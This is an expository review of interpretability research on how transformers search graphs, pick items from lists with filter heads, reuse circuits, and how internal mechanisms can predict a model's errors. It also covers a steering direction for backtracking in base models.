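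Saparov and colleagues call the network's method *path merging*. Each node's token position stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. In each layer, at all positions simultaneously, attention copies the set stored at a node on the edge of the current set, and the network merges the two sets. On the path A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H → I, the set at A could grow as follows.

| After layer | Furthest node in A's set | Steps from A |
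|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 1 |
| 2 | C | 2 |
| 3 | E | 4 |
| 4 | I | 8 |

At the start of the third layer, for example, A's set extends to C and C's set extends to E, so merging them extends A's set to E. The reach can double with every layer after the first, so n layers can cover 2^(n − 1) steps. Six layers could cover 32 steps, compared with six for a method that traced one edge per layer.

To test this account on 2,000 graphs, the researchers changed individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer, then changed parts of the input to see what information those weights depended on. In almost all of the graphs, they could trace an unbroken series of merges from every node on the path to the answer, but they found no such series in a network with random weights. This is good evidence that the trained network merges paths, though the researchers acknowledge that it may also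 use other methods.

The merges often fell short of a full doubling. The network had more layers than it needed, so training did not push it to make every merge as large as possible. This would explain why a network trained on up to 12 steps of lookahead also handled 13 and 14 steps but no more, even though six layers are enough for longer searches.

Saparov and colleagues' main networks also differ from language models in that each position could read all the others, while a position in a language model can read only earlier ones. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that Saparov and colleagues' positive results on star graphs come only from networks without this restriction. But *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) found that networks with the restriction also merge edges progressively from layer to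 layer.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), an earlier study of trees, found that a network combined tracing and merging. The network traced the path backwards at the last token and, in parallel, traced parts of the path at other tokens. It then merged those parts at the last token, which let it move several steps at once. Replacing the partial paths at the other tokens with ones from different problems did not change performance on paths of up to four steps and barely changed it at five, so tracing at the last token was evidently enough for short paths.

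Other training can produce a dedicated mechanism that doesn't search step by step. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks to write the shortest path in graphs of up to 10 nodes. After the first layer, edges close together in the graph tended to have similar activations. In the second layer, some heads attended to the edges at the current node and others to the edges at the target. The researchers propose that the network moves along whichever edge seems closest to the target. They wrote a separate program that does this, and it found the shortest path 99.32% of the time, compared with 99.42% for the network. Its score shows that the method works, but is weak evidence that the network uses it, because any good method would score about the same.

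### Larger graphs

Path merging needs few layers, but networks often fail to learn it on large graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 networks with eight layers each for every maximum graph size, using different random starting weights. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero.

On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks found a partial solution sooner but were not consistently better at finding the full one. The same pattern appeared in networks that read only earlier tokens, as language models do.

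Dividing the search into visible steps did not help enough either. In one experiment, the network received the nodes that a *depth-first* search had visited so far and had to predict the next one. Such a search follows one route until it reaches a dead end, then returns to a node with unexplored edges. Three layers were enough to learn this task for every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew, and larger networks needed more computation to learn it.

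### Learning from the answer alone

A language model might do better because it has learned a lot from text before it sees a graph problem. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) compared language models with a small transformer that learned only star graphs, and required all of them to name the first node without writing any steps. They trained each model separately on each combination of branch length and number of branches, with only the final answer as the target. They did not train GPT-5.4, because outsiders can't finetune it.

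| Model | Training examples for each combination | Longest branch above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights | 100,000 | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 steps |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 steps |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 steps |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | None, but three solved examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

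These limits are generous, because a model only had to do detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches. With k branches, guessing is right 1/k of the time, so the researchers measured

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. On six-step graphs with ten branches, GPT-5.4 had a skill of 0.36. It therefore got about 42% right, when guessing would get 10%. Averaged over all numbers of branches, its skill was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six. Without examples in the prompt, its limit was five steps.

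The length of the branches matters more than the size of the graph. GPT-4o failed on graphs with two branches of six nodes (13 nodes in total) but solved graphs with ten branches of three nodes (31 in total). The small transformer learned three steps but failed at four, whether it had 8, 16 or 32 layers.

Training on the answer alone gives a network little feedback on partial progress. The models first learned to name any node next to the source, which is no better than guessing among the branches. After that, learning to trace three of the five steps back from the target would not improve accuracy, because it would not identify the correct branch. Accuracy jumped abruptly from chance to nearly 100% in the successful cases, while in the failures the small transformer memorised its training graphs.

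Some results suggest that chance partly determines which graphs a model learns to solve. Qwen3-32B learned five-step graphs with four or five branches, but not the smaller ones with two or three. Qwen3-8B learned four-step graphs with every number of branches except two. These results are hard to explain by a fixed limit on how far the models can look ahead.

A clearer sign is that models can carry out searches they could not learn directly. Models trained only on six-, seven- or eight-step graphs never did better than guessing. But Qwen3-32B, trained only on five-step graphs, still beat chance on eight-step graphs, and GPT-4o did at least as well. Each additional step repeats the same operation, so a model that has learned the operation can apply it a few more times. This also accounts for the much longer searches in Saparov and colleagues' networks, whose training included easy graphs on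 which tracing only one or two steps was already enough to beat chance.

Models can also find longer paths with other training methods. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* that two small Qwen3 models learned only two or three steps from the answer alone, but 15 or more when training also included a signal for each intermediate step. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a network trained to predict its own next internal state reached nearly 100% accuracy on all the star graphs tested. The limits in the table therefore describe what models learn from final answers, and a transformer can do more in one forward pass.

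The number of steps is still limited, because each result has to be ready before a later layer can use it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a way to calculate an upper bound on how long a computation can run without readable intermediate steps. In practice, models may fail well before they reach that bound. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes failures in which a model worked out the first step too late for the remaining layers to use it. Learning can also require too much data. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), small models learned to answer questions such as "Who is the instructor of the instructor of Jennifer?", but the number of training questions they needed grew exponentially with the number of relations in the chain.

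GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models may look further ahead, given how much Claude Mythos 5.2 has improved at solving problems without written reasoning.

### Copying when the branch has two steps

Xu and colleagues left out two-step branches because a model can solve them by copying. Suppose the branch is 4 – 1 – 8 and the target is 8. The answer, 1, is the node connected to the target, so the model only has to find where else 8 appears in the prompt and copy the number beside it.

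Language models do something very similar in ordinary text with attention heads called *induction heads*, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. This helps a model continue a repeated name or phrase. If the edge appears in the list as "8 1", an induction head at the target can supply the answer. If it appears as "1 8", the model needs a head that copies the token that came before. Copying is useful in so many kinds of text that a pretrained model probably reuses it here.

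In theory, a model could search further by chaining several copies, but we still lack evidence that any language model does so. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) describes a way to do this. One head would copy the result of the first step into a position where another head could use it for the second. Repeating this would make the search's reach grow exponentially with the number of layers, as in path merging. The network that the researchers trained did not work this way.

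The small transformer in Xu and colleagues' study seems to work backwards from the target. On three-step graphs with three to five branches, it attended mostly to the edges of the correct branch, starting with the target in early layers and moving to nodes closer to the source in later ones. This pattern did not appear on graphs with two branches, perhaps because the network can follow one branch forwards and choose the other if the first doesn't reach the target. The researchers did not intervene on the attention, so they can't rule out that the answer depends on something else.

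### Stopping too early on the right branch

Mistakes on longer branches also suggest that the models work backwards. Suppose a model has learned to search branches of three steps, such as 4 – 1 – 8 – 5. It starts at 5 and moves back to 8 and then to 1, which is the answer. If it takes the same two steps back on the branch 4 – 1 – 8 – 5 – 12 – 11, it goes from 11 to 12 and then to 5. It has found the right branch but stopped before reaching 1.

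Xu and colleagues found many such errors when they tested models on branches longer than those in training. In Qwen2.5-7B, 95% of wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch. A model that was only guessing would usually name a node next to the source, as models did when their training had failed.

These errors were less dominant in the stronger models. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models learn several search strategies at once, while smaller ones depend on one, but they did not test this. It is unclear how often the wrong answer was the exact node where a fixed number of backward steps would end. If it usually was, one could predict the wrong answer itself as well as the branch.

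### Writing the path backwards

The task became easy when Xu and colleagues let the models write the path backward, from the target to the first node, as in "5 8 1". All four Qwen models learned it within about 20 training updates, even with branches of 20 steps, where their average skill was at least 0.99.

Each node the model writes becomes part of its input, so each forward pass needs only a single lookup in the list of edges to find the next one. The model does this by repeating the copying operation that solves a two-step branch. It is also now trained to predict the right node at every step, so it improves even if it gets only some of them right.

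These two advantages are hard to separate in this experiment, but another experiment helps. Xu and colleagues trained the small transformer to write the whole path, then gradually removed the written nodes from its training until it gave only the answer. With two branches, it could then search six steps in a single forward pass, compared with three when it learned from answers alone. It needed the written steps only while learning the longer search. But with three or more branches, it failed beyond three steps.

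Differences in the graphs and the networks may explain why written steps worked so well here when Saparov and colleagues' networks still struggled with them. Star graphs are much easier to search backwards, since each node on a branch has only one way back to the source. A depth-first search through a general graph has to choose among several edges and remember which nodes it has visited. Saparov and colleagues also used small networks without pretraining. Xu and colleagues' small transformer had some trouble with written steps too, and failed to learn 20-step graphs with ten branches.

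### Heads that pick items from a list

Much everyday search only requires finding the item in a list that meets a condition, with no path to follow. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found a set of attention heads, which they call *filter heads*, that do this for many different conditions in a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

Suppose one prompt lists "bus, peach, guitar" and asks for the fruit, and another lists "train, shirt, plum" and asks for the vehicle. At the end of the second prompt, a filter head attends to "train". When the researchers replaced its query there with the query from the end of the first prompt, the head attended to "plum" instead. Replacing the query worked even when the first list contained no fruit. The query therefore carries the condition "is a fruit" rather than a particular fruit.

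Changing one head was often too little to change the model's answer, so the researchers searched for a group of heads whose queries would change it together. For choosing one object from a list, they found 79, which is less than 2% of the model's heads. Replacing these queries made the model choose the intended item in 86% of cases. They also worked on conditions that the researchers had not used to find them, though not equally well:

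| Condition | Intended item chosen |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% |
| A person's profession | 84% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% |
| A person's nationality | 50% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4% |

The queries also worked when moved between languages and list formats. Adding the query for "fruit" to the one for "vehicle" made the model choose an item that was either a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases. The near-total failure on rhymes suggests that the heads compare meanings and can't test for other properties of a word.

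In a further experiment, the researchers inserted the query for "fruit" and also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases. The head thus matches a condition in its query against a meaning in each key, much as a boundary head matches a character count against a line width.

To test whether the model needs filter heads, Sen Sharma and colleagues switched off the heads they had identified for each of six tasks. They used only questions the intact model had answered correctly.

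| Task | Heads switched off | Accuracy | Accuracy with random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Choose it from lettered options | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Choose the first matching item | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Choose the last matching item | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matching items | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check whether any item matches | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

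The four selection tasks clearly depend on these heads, but counting and checking barely do, even though both seem to require the same comparison. Heads found on the counting task partly worked on selection, but heads found on selection didn't work on counting. So a task that seems to need a shared circuit can still depend mostly on something else.

Even for selection, the model's method depends on whether the question comes before or after the list. If the question comes first, the model can check each item as it reads it and store with that item whether it matches. The researchers tested this by replacing one item's activations with those from a prompt in which that item was the right answer, while making sure that no other item was marked as a match. The model then tended to choose the marked item, even though it didn't meet the condition in the question. When the question came after the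 list, the mark had little effect. The filter heads remain partly active when the question comes first, but the model no longer relies mainly on them to find the answer.

### Borrowed circuits and the need for written steps

Filter heads are the best evidence of shared machinery in this area, because the same query has the same effect in different tasks. Like the countdown heads, they are more naturally described as one general mechanism than as a mechanism that formed for one task and was later borrowed for another. Finding the fruit and finding the actor are the same operation with different conditions, and nothing suggests that the heads first formed for one of them.

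Models are also unlikely to use filter heads to search a graph. Filter heads seem to depend on meaning, whereas node numbers are arbitrary labels, and each step of the search requires finding the same label again. Induction heads are better candidates, but Xu and colleagues did not look for them in the pretrained models.

There is some indirect evidence that language models reuse machinery from other tasks for graph search. GPT-4o learned five-step graphs from 100 examples, while the small transformer failed to learn four-step graphs from 100,000. Extra layers didn't close that gap, so GPT-4o probably learned something useful in pretraining. Ordinary text contains few star graphs, so this machinery likely formed for other purposes. It could be a way of following chains of relationships in prose, or just better copying. Researchers could test this in Qwen3-32B, whose weights are public, by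 patching an intermediate result from a chain such as "Ann reports to Ben, and Ben reports to Cara" into a graph problem with the same labels.

The large benefit of written steps shows how much of a search a model can complete in one forward pass after a certain kind of training, but not whether the lookup it repeats is also used for other tasks. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dedicated search mechanism that needs a record of earlier steps. A simplified transformer explores a tree that it can't see in advance. At each node it chooses a branch or goes back up, and it receives a reward only for reaching the goal.

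One attention head looks up which branches the transformer has already tried at the current node and makes them less likely. Another detects dead ends and makes the transformer go back. Yang and colleagues prove that training on trees one and two levels deep is enough to learn both rules, and that the same rules work on deeper trees. The transformer never has to look several steps ahead, because its history shows where it has been. Reasoning models also go back after failed attempts, but this proof doesn't show that they use the same two heads. This transformer learned only to search trees, so its need for a record doesn't come from borrowing circuits from other tasks.

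## Whether borrowed routines fail differently, and whether this can be predicted

A model that reuses its addition circuit to calculate with calendar months makes mistakes, but so does a network trained only to add. To find out whether borrowing changes how a model fails, we have to determine where each error arises and whether a dedicated mechanism would have made it too.

### Five places where a routine can fail

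A model can give a wrong answer even when a borrowed routine calculates correctly. The model also has to activate the routine, put the new task's inputs into a form the routine can use, and convert the result into the kind of answer the task requires. The routine's other uses can also interfere.

| Where the failure arises | Example in a language model | Can a dedicated mechanism fail this way? |
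|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't engage the routine | Sums in number words that barely use the digit circuit | Yes, on an unfamiliar kind of input |
| The model converts the input badly | Number words that reach the adder garbled (plausible but unproven) | Yes, as in a network that predicts taxi routes |
| The routine itself miscalculates | Missed carries in long sums; searches that stop partway along the right branch | Yes, as when the Pizza network confuses certain sums |
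| The model converts the result badly | Months past the end of the cycle; possibly miscounted lists | Yes, if it has to turn a position on a circle into a number or word |
| Another use of the same components interferes | The characters `@@`, which disrupt line breaks | Not from another task, but a rival method for the same task can interfere |

Some of these placements are tentative. Researchers disagree about whether models miscount lists because their internal count is inaccurate or because they fail to write out an accurate one. The search errors come from models finetuned on graphs, and it is unclear how much of their search method they borrowed from other tasks.

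Only the last kind of failure requires the components to have a second use, and something similar can happen even in a network with a single task. For example, the small modular-addition network kept using memorised answers while its rotation mechanism was growing.

The place where a routine fails is therefore a poor guide to whether the model borrowed it. The pattern of errors is more informative.

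### Errors at the edge of training

Dedicated mechanisms typically fail on problems that are longer or larger than those in training. For example, one of Saparov and colleagues' search networks, trained on up to 12 steps of lookahead, handled 14 steps but no more.

Queloz and Beckmann describe another example, a transformer trained from scratch to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan. It nearly always chose a legal turn on ordinary trips, but did much worse when researchers often forced the taxi to turn away from its destination. The researchers concluded that it had not learned the street map, but a later analysis recovered an accurate map from its activations. On detours, and on trips twice as long as those in training, the network recorded the taxi's position on this map too weakly, so noise could make it act as if the taxi were at another intersection.

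A borrowed routine also has these limits, but the new task can expose others. We would expect it to fail wherever the new task differs from the one that shaped it, even on small and common problems. The month errors fit this expectation, because they occur when the count crosses the end of the year, which a mechanism that rotated around a circle of twelve would handle correctly.

Rarity might explain some of the same errors, because a mechanism trained only on months would also have been trained on few very long intervals. Rarity is a less convincing explanation for errors on "four months after November", since people presumably often count across the new year. Separating the two explanations would require comparing networks that differ only in whether they had an older routine to reuse.

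### Addition with and without pretraining

The closest thing to such a comparison is *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-2, already an old model by then. The task was to add two numbers up to 260, in questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". The researchers trained some networks from random weights and others after pretraining on ordinary text. In a further test, they used pretrained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input, and initialized all the other weights randomly.

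| Network | Before training on sums | Accuracy on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Pretrained on text | 99.74% |
| GPT-2 XL | Random weights | 94.44% |
| GPT-2 small | Random weights | 53.95% |
| GPT-2 small | Pretrained embeddings, kept fixed, with other weights random | 100% |

GPT-2 XL made about 21 times as many errors without pretraining as with it. In GPT-2 small, pretrained embeddings alone removed the errors in all five runs.

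The pretrained GPT-2 XL added numbers by combining features with long periods, which gave the rough size of the sum, and features with periods of about 10 or less, which gave its last digit. When Zhou and colleagues removed the long-period features from the MLP blocks, accuracy fell to 35.9%, with errors of 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short-period features from the attention layers reduced accuracy to 78.4% and produced errors smaller than 6.

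GPT-2 XL trained from scratch showed no sign of the short periods, and its answers were often off by one, with nearly the right size but the wrong last digit. When larger pretrained models given only four solved examples made mistakes, they usually got the last digit right but the size wrong. In GPT-J, 93% of errors were multiples of 10, and in Phi-2, another open model, 73% were.

This is the best evidence that the two kinds of training lead to different errors, but it comes from comparing different models. GPT-J and Phi-2 are larger than GPT-2 XL and had no extra training on these sums. The pretrained GPT-2 XL would be a fairer comparison, but it made fewer than three errors per thousand sums.

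GPT-2 also may not have borrowed an adder. In the experiment with fixed embeddings, the network started with a good representation of numbers but had to learn to add, so its adder was new. The embeddings also represented the words in the questions, which a network with random weights had to learn along with the arithmetic.

### How later experiments changed the picture

Zhou and colleagues concluded that pretraining was crucial for learning the more precise method. The same four researchers and a fifth revised that conclusion in *Convergent Evolution*. They trained networks of about 300 million weights from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits. The networks developed clear features for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and became nearly perfect at addition without seeing any ordinary text.

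The difference came largely from how the tokenizer splits numbers. In the 2024 experiments, every number and answer fit into one token. In a similar setting with answers up to 999, the new networks did not reliably develop periodic features. With one common training method, one run learned to add unseen numbers and another failed. When networks were then given the same six-digit sums in two notations, only the network whose tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits learned the periodic features.

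The original comparison therefore used a notation in which models are especially likely to learn a poor dedicated mechanism. Pretraining helped in that notation, but models can learn to add from scratch without making off-by-one errors.

*Convergent Evolution* also has a better-controlled experiment on what pretraining contributes. The researchers pretrained two networks of the same design on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, except that for one network they replaced every number with a random one, preserving only how often each number occurred overall. They then finetuned both on six-digit and nine-digit addition, and the network that had seen the real numbers learned both tasks much faster.

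Both networks had number embeddings with strong waves of period 2, 5 and 10. A linear probe could read the last digit well from the network trained on real numbers, but did no better than guessing on the other. A researcher who looked only at the waves would have had no reason to expect one network to learn faster.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Place each number from 0 to 999 on a line, at its last digit plus 20 times its number of tens. The numbers 0 to 9 then lie at positions 0 to 9, and the numbers 10 to 19 at positions 20 to 29. The pattern repeats every ten numbers, so it contains a wave of period 10. But a linear classifier for ten digits can only cut the line into ten stretches, and a long stretch contains every last digit about equally often. Its accuracy can't exceed

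1/10 + 9/1000 = 10.9%

This experiment holds network size, the amount of text, the notation and the task constant. It measures how fast the networks learn, not which errors they make, so it leaves the main question open.

Comparisons between the other cases in this field are much less controlled. The modular adder was a tiny network that trained on a large share of all possible sums and received each number as a single symbol. Llama-3.1-8B learned about months from whatever was in its training text and had to interpret a sentence. Questions that cross the end of the year are also harder for a base-ten adder than for a method that uses rotation, so a task's difficulty can't be measured independently of the method. A fairer test would be to train one copy of a network on plain sums and another on something unrelated for just as long, then train both on month questions and compare their wrong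 answers.

### Checking whether a model used the expected mechanism

Even without knowing whether a routine is borrowed, researchers can try to predict errors from its mechanism in two ways. They can work out in advance which problems should produce errors, as with sums that the Pizza network confuses, or they can look inside the model as it answers and estimate whether that particular answer is right.

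Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested the second approach under distribution shift. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks, including choosing the right name, judging whether an item's price lies between two amounts, and answering exam questions. They changed the inputs in ten ways that should not affect the method, such as replacing dollars with another currency or adding typing errors.

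Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, tests whether an intermediate result still does its usual job. Take a text in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives somebody a drink. The model should answer "Mary", so the intermediate result is that the answer is the second name. The method has four steps:

1. Use distributed alignment search, on texts that the model completes correctly, to find the directions that hold this position.
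2. Run the model on a new text, perhaps with names from another language, and save its activation along those directions.
3. Insert the saved activation into a solved text that begins with Anna and Tom. If the model chose the second name in the new text, it should now answer "Tom".
4. Repeat this with other solved texts and count how often the expected name appears.

A low count suggests that the model reached its answer some other way, which makes the answer less trustworthy. The researchers don't need to know the right answer for the new text or collect examples of wrong answers beforehand.

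They compared this with the model's confidence, measured by the probability of the tokens it wrote, and with a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence (best version) | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
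|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, with another currency | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, in another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts, with different solved examples | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, with distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller on familiar inputs, where confidence predicted correct exam answers slightly better (0.81 against 0.79) and the probe did better on prices (0.96 against 0.91). Few of the many signals that accompany right answers on familiar problems still do so when the inputs change.

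The method depends on knowing at least part of the mechanism. The exam questions ranged from algebra to law, so Huang and colleagues knew little more than how the model handles the multiple-choice format. The method also requires running the model many times for each answer.

Some intermediate results in early layers transfer almost perfectly between texts but predict errors poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it will go on to answer correctly. De Varda and colleagues similarly found that, for sums written in words, engaging the digit circuit did not guarantee a right answer.

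The two studies had different results on how well confidence predicts errors. Switching from digits to words is also a distribution shift, yet the spread of the next-token probabilities predicted errors there at least as well as the digit circuit did. The difference may come from how the researchers measured the mechanism. De Varda and colleagues added up how much a set of neurons contributed to an answer, whereas Huang and colleagues checked whether a particular piece of information had the expected effect.

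### Whether a model uses the same circuit throughout a task

A model might also give itself away by changing its method when it should not. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested this on addition in Gemma-2-2B. The two numbers each had one to eight digits, which gave 64 kinds of sum. For each kind, Sun estimated the importance of every connection e in the model:

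c(e) = average of (score with e ablated − score of the intact model)

Sun then ranked more than 79,000 connections by importance for each kind of sum and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the connections have the same order of importance for two kinds of sum.

Sun grouped kinds of sum whose rankings correlated at 0.6 or more, which gave about five families. Sums with a longer first number formed a different family from those with a longer second number. Gemma-2-2B usually did better when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. A model with one general method should do equally well in either order, since a + b equals b + a.

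With a threshold of 0.4, however, all 64 kinds of sum belonged to one family, so the number of methods a model appears to have depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. The rankings could also differ because the digits take different routes into a single adder, since numbers of different lengths put their digits in different places.

Sun's second experiment shows why a change of circuit isn't always a bad sign. It tested phi-1.5, a small open model, on logical expressions. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value doesn't change the answer, but phi-1.5 used a measurably different circuit when there were brackets, and its accuracy fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer. The circuits differed there too, but accuracy remained stable.

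The same observation thus accompanied failure in one task and success in the other. To predict which will happen, a researcher must already know whether the two kinds of problem require the same method. Sun also did not test whether circuits predict accuracy better than simpler information, such as the model's confidence or the lengths of the numbers. Changes in circuit correlated with changes in accuracy, but the results don't establish that the circuits caused the errors.

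### An isolated circuit can be too successful

Even a well-studied circuit can give the wrong prediction when the prompt changes. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the names task in GPT-2 small. The accepted account was that the model finds the names in the text, rules out any that appear twice, and outputs the one that remains.

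Nainani and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before the part where John gives the drink. Both names now appear twice, so the accepted method would rule out both. Adding another sentence about Mary brings her name to three appearances. The table shows the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", for the whole model and for the original circuit with everything outside it ablated.

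| Times John and Mary appear | Whole model | Original circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| 2 and 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The model did worse on the longer texts but still favoured Mary. The accepted method predicts that it would fail, whereas judging by the isolated circuit, it should have done almost as well as before.

The circuit did so well because isolating it by ablation removed the routes that would have carried information about the repetition of "Mary". The circuit received only the repetition of "John", so it always correctly ruled out John. The whole model receives both repetitions, and some of its heads divide their attention between them.

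The model mostly kept using the same circuit when the prompt changed. When the researchers searched again for a circuit on each longer text, they recovered all 26 original components and all 110 original connections, along with 10 more connections for the first variant and 20 more for the second. This is good evidence that the model reuses its components, but the same components can perform differently when they receive additional inputs.

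On the longer texts, the model also did better when Mary's name came first, apparently because one early head attends more to whichever name appears first. The accepted method would not predict this weakness.

### Whether a general circuit justifies wider trust

Queloz and Beckmann argue that a general circuit can justify trusting a model on untested cases. They imagine a doctor who asks a model about an unusual patient. A high benchmark score is limited evidence, because the model may have used shortcuts to get it. A record of similar cases would help more, but the doctor can't tell which cases are similar in the ways that matter without already understanding the disease. Trust in a new answer therefore has to rest on something inside the model that persists from case to case.

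How far that trust extends depends on what persists. A learned connection between a disease and its symptoms supports trust in diagnoses of that disease, while a circuit that can add any two numbers supports trust in a much wider range of answers. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of the adder in Llama-3.1-8B, and expect the model to handle unseen addition problems in various forms if it uses the adder and the adder controls the answer.

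The example is less reassuring than they suggest, because on month questions Llama-3.1-8B often computed the correct sum with a general adder and then named the wrong month.

Their full account is consistent with this, because it requires sound circuitry for the whole task, which for questions about months includes a reliable conversion. But this requirement makes a general circuit weaker grounds for wider trust, since most of the justification now comes from checking, for each kind of question, that everything before and after the adder works too.

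They also warn against the opposite inference, that a model must be failing whenever a known circuit is idle, because another circuit may do the same job. They cite a study in which twenty searches of GPT-2 found several circuits with little in common, each able to perform the task alone. For sums in number words, though, the answer was almost always wrong when the digit circuit was only weakly engaged, so those models seem to have had no good substitute. An idle circuit is a useful warning only where a model lacks alternatives, and researchers have to establish this for each task.

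Checking all these conditions for every kind of question would require a nearly complete account of how the model works. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, 2026, Lindsey writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that such accounts have proved difficult to produce. The team shifted from trying to explain networks fully to safety work that can produce results within 18 months.

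Deciding whether to trust a particular answer may not require a complete account of how the model produced it. Huang and colleagues needed only one or a few intermediate results for each task to predict correctness better than the model's confidence did in most of their tests. But it matters which intermediate result is checked. On a question about months, checking only that the model computed the right sum would miss many wrong answers, because the error comes after the sum.

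## Drawing out abilities whose parts are already present

Checking a model's intermediate results can also help explain a wrong answer. The model may have a working routine that the question doesn't trigger. It may compute the right result without using it in the answer, or it may have all the parts it needs but nothing that combines them. All three look like a missing ability when only the answer is visible, but they need different remedies.

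| Fault | Possible example | Remedy that should work | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question doesn't engage a working routine | Sums in Italian number words that barely use the digit circuit | Reword the question or show a solved example | Patch in the routine's inputs; the model should then answer correctly |
| Later layers don't use the result | Lists that a model miscounts, if it has the right count internally | Slightly change how the model reads out the result | Copy the result into a kind of question the model handles well; it should give the right answer there |
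| Nothing combines the parts | Graph searches of more than a few steps | Let the model write out the steps, or train it on combined problems | Test each part alone, then state the intermediate result in the prompt; the model should be able to finish |

A remedy's success doesn't show which fault the model had, because finetuning or written steps could repair any of them. For example, a model that first rewrites Italian number words as digits may then use an adder that it would otherwise not use. The tests in the last column are more specific because each supplies only one thing. Copying activations from a format the model can solve into one it fails on can also copy the answer, so a test of whether the routine itself works has to supply only the inputs.

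The best place to fix an error can also differ from where it appears. Many of Llama-3.1-8B's errors on month questions, for example, seem to arise after the addition, but training an early layer fixed them far better than training a later one.

### A signal for backtracking in a base model

Reasoning models are language models further trained to write long chains of thought. They often write "Wait" and then try another approach or check their work, which researchers call *backtracking*. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, investigated whether this training builds the behaviour from scratch. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by finetuning Llama-3.1-8B to imitate its much larger reasoning model, R1.

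They looked for a direction in the base model's activations that precedes backtracking:

1. The reasoning model wrote solutions to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked.
2. The base model read the same solutions. The researchers recorded its residual stream at layer 10 of 32, over a window of five tokens that began 12 tokens before each backtracking sentence.
3. They averaged these activations and subtracted the average for the solutions in general:

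   v = average activation shortly before backtracking − average activation overall

4. They added v, multiplied by a chosen strength, to each model's activations as it wrote new text.

The window usually covers the beginning of the previous sentence, so v reflects something that happens before the word "Wait". Directions taken from this window worked better than those taken from the backtracking sentence.

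Adding v made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A direction derived in the same way from the reasoning model's own activations had about the same effect. But neither direction made the base model backtrack at any strength the researchers tried.

The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, compared with about 0.02 for two typical random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. However, finetuning started from the base model's weights, and both models were given the same text, so directions for many other properties of the text might be just as similar. The steering experiment is better evidence that the reasoning model uses something the base model already represented.

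Ward and colleagues compared v with five other changes to the reasoning model's activations. They added the average activation, added random noise, amplified the existing activations, and tried two other directions, one derived from sentences that made deductions and one from sentences that set up the problem. All five had much weaker effects than v, although noise made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often. Apparently, some of its backtracking is easy to trigger by disturbing the model.

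They also used the logit lens to check whether v simply promotes words such as "wait" and "but". The base model's direction at layer 10 did not promote them. Some directions from later layers of the reasoning model did, but they were less effective for steering.

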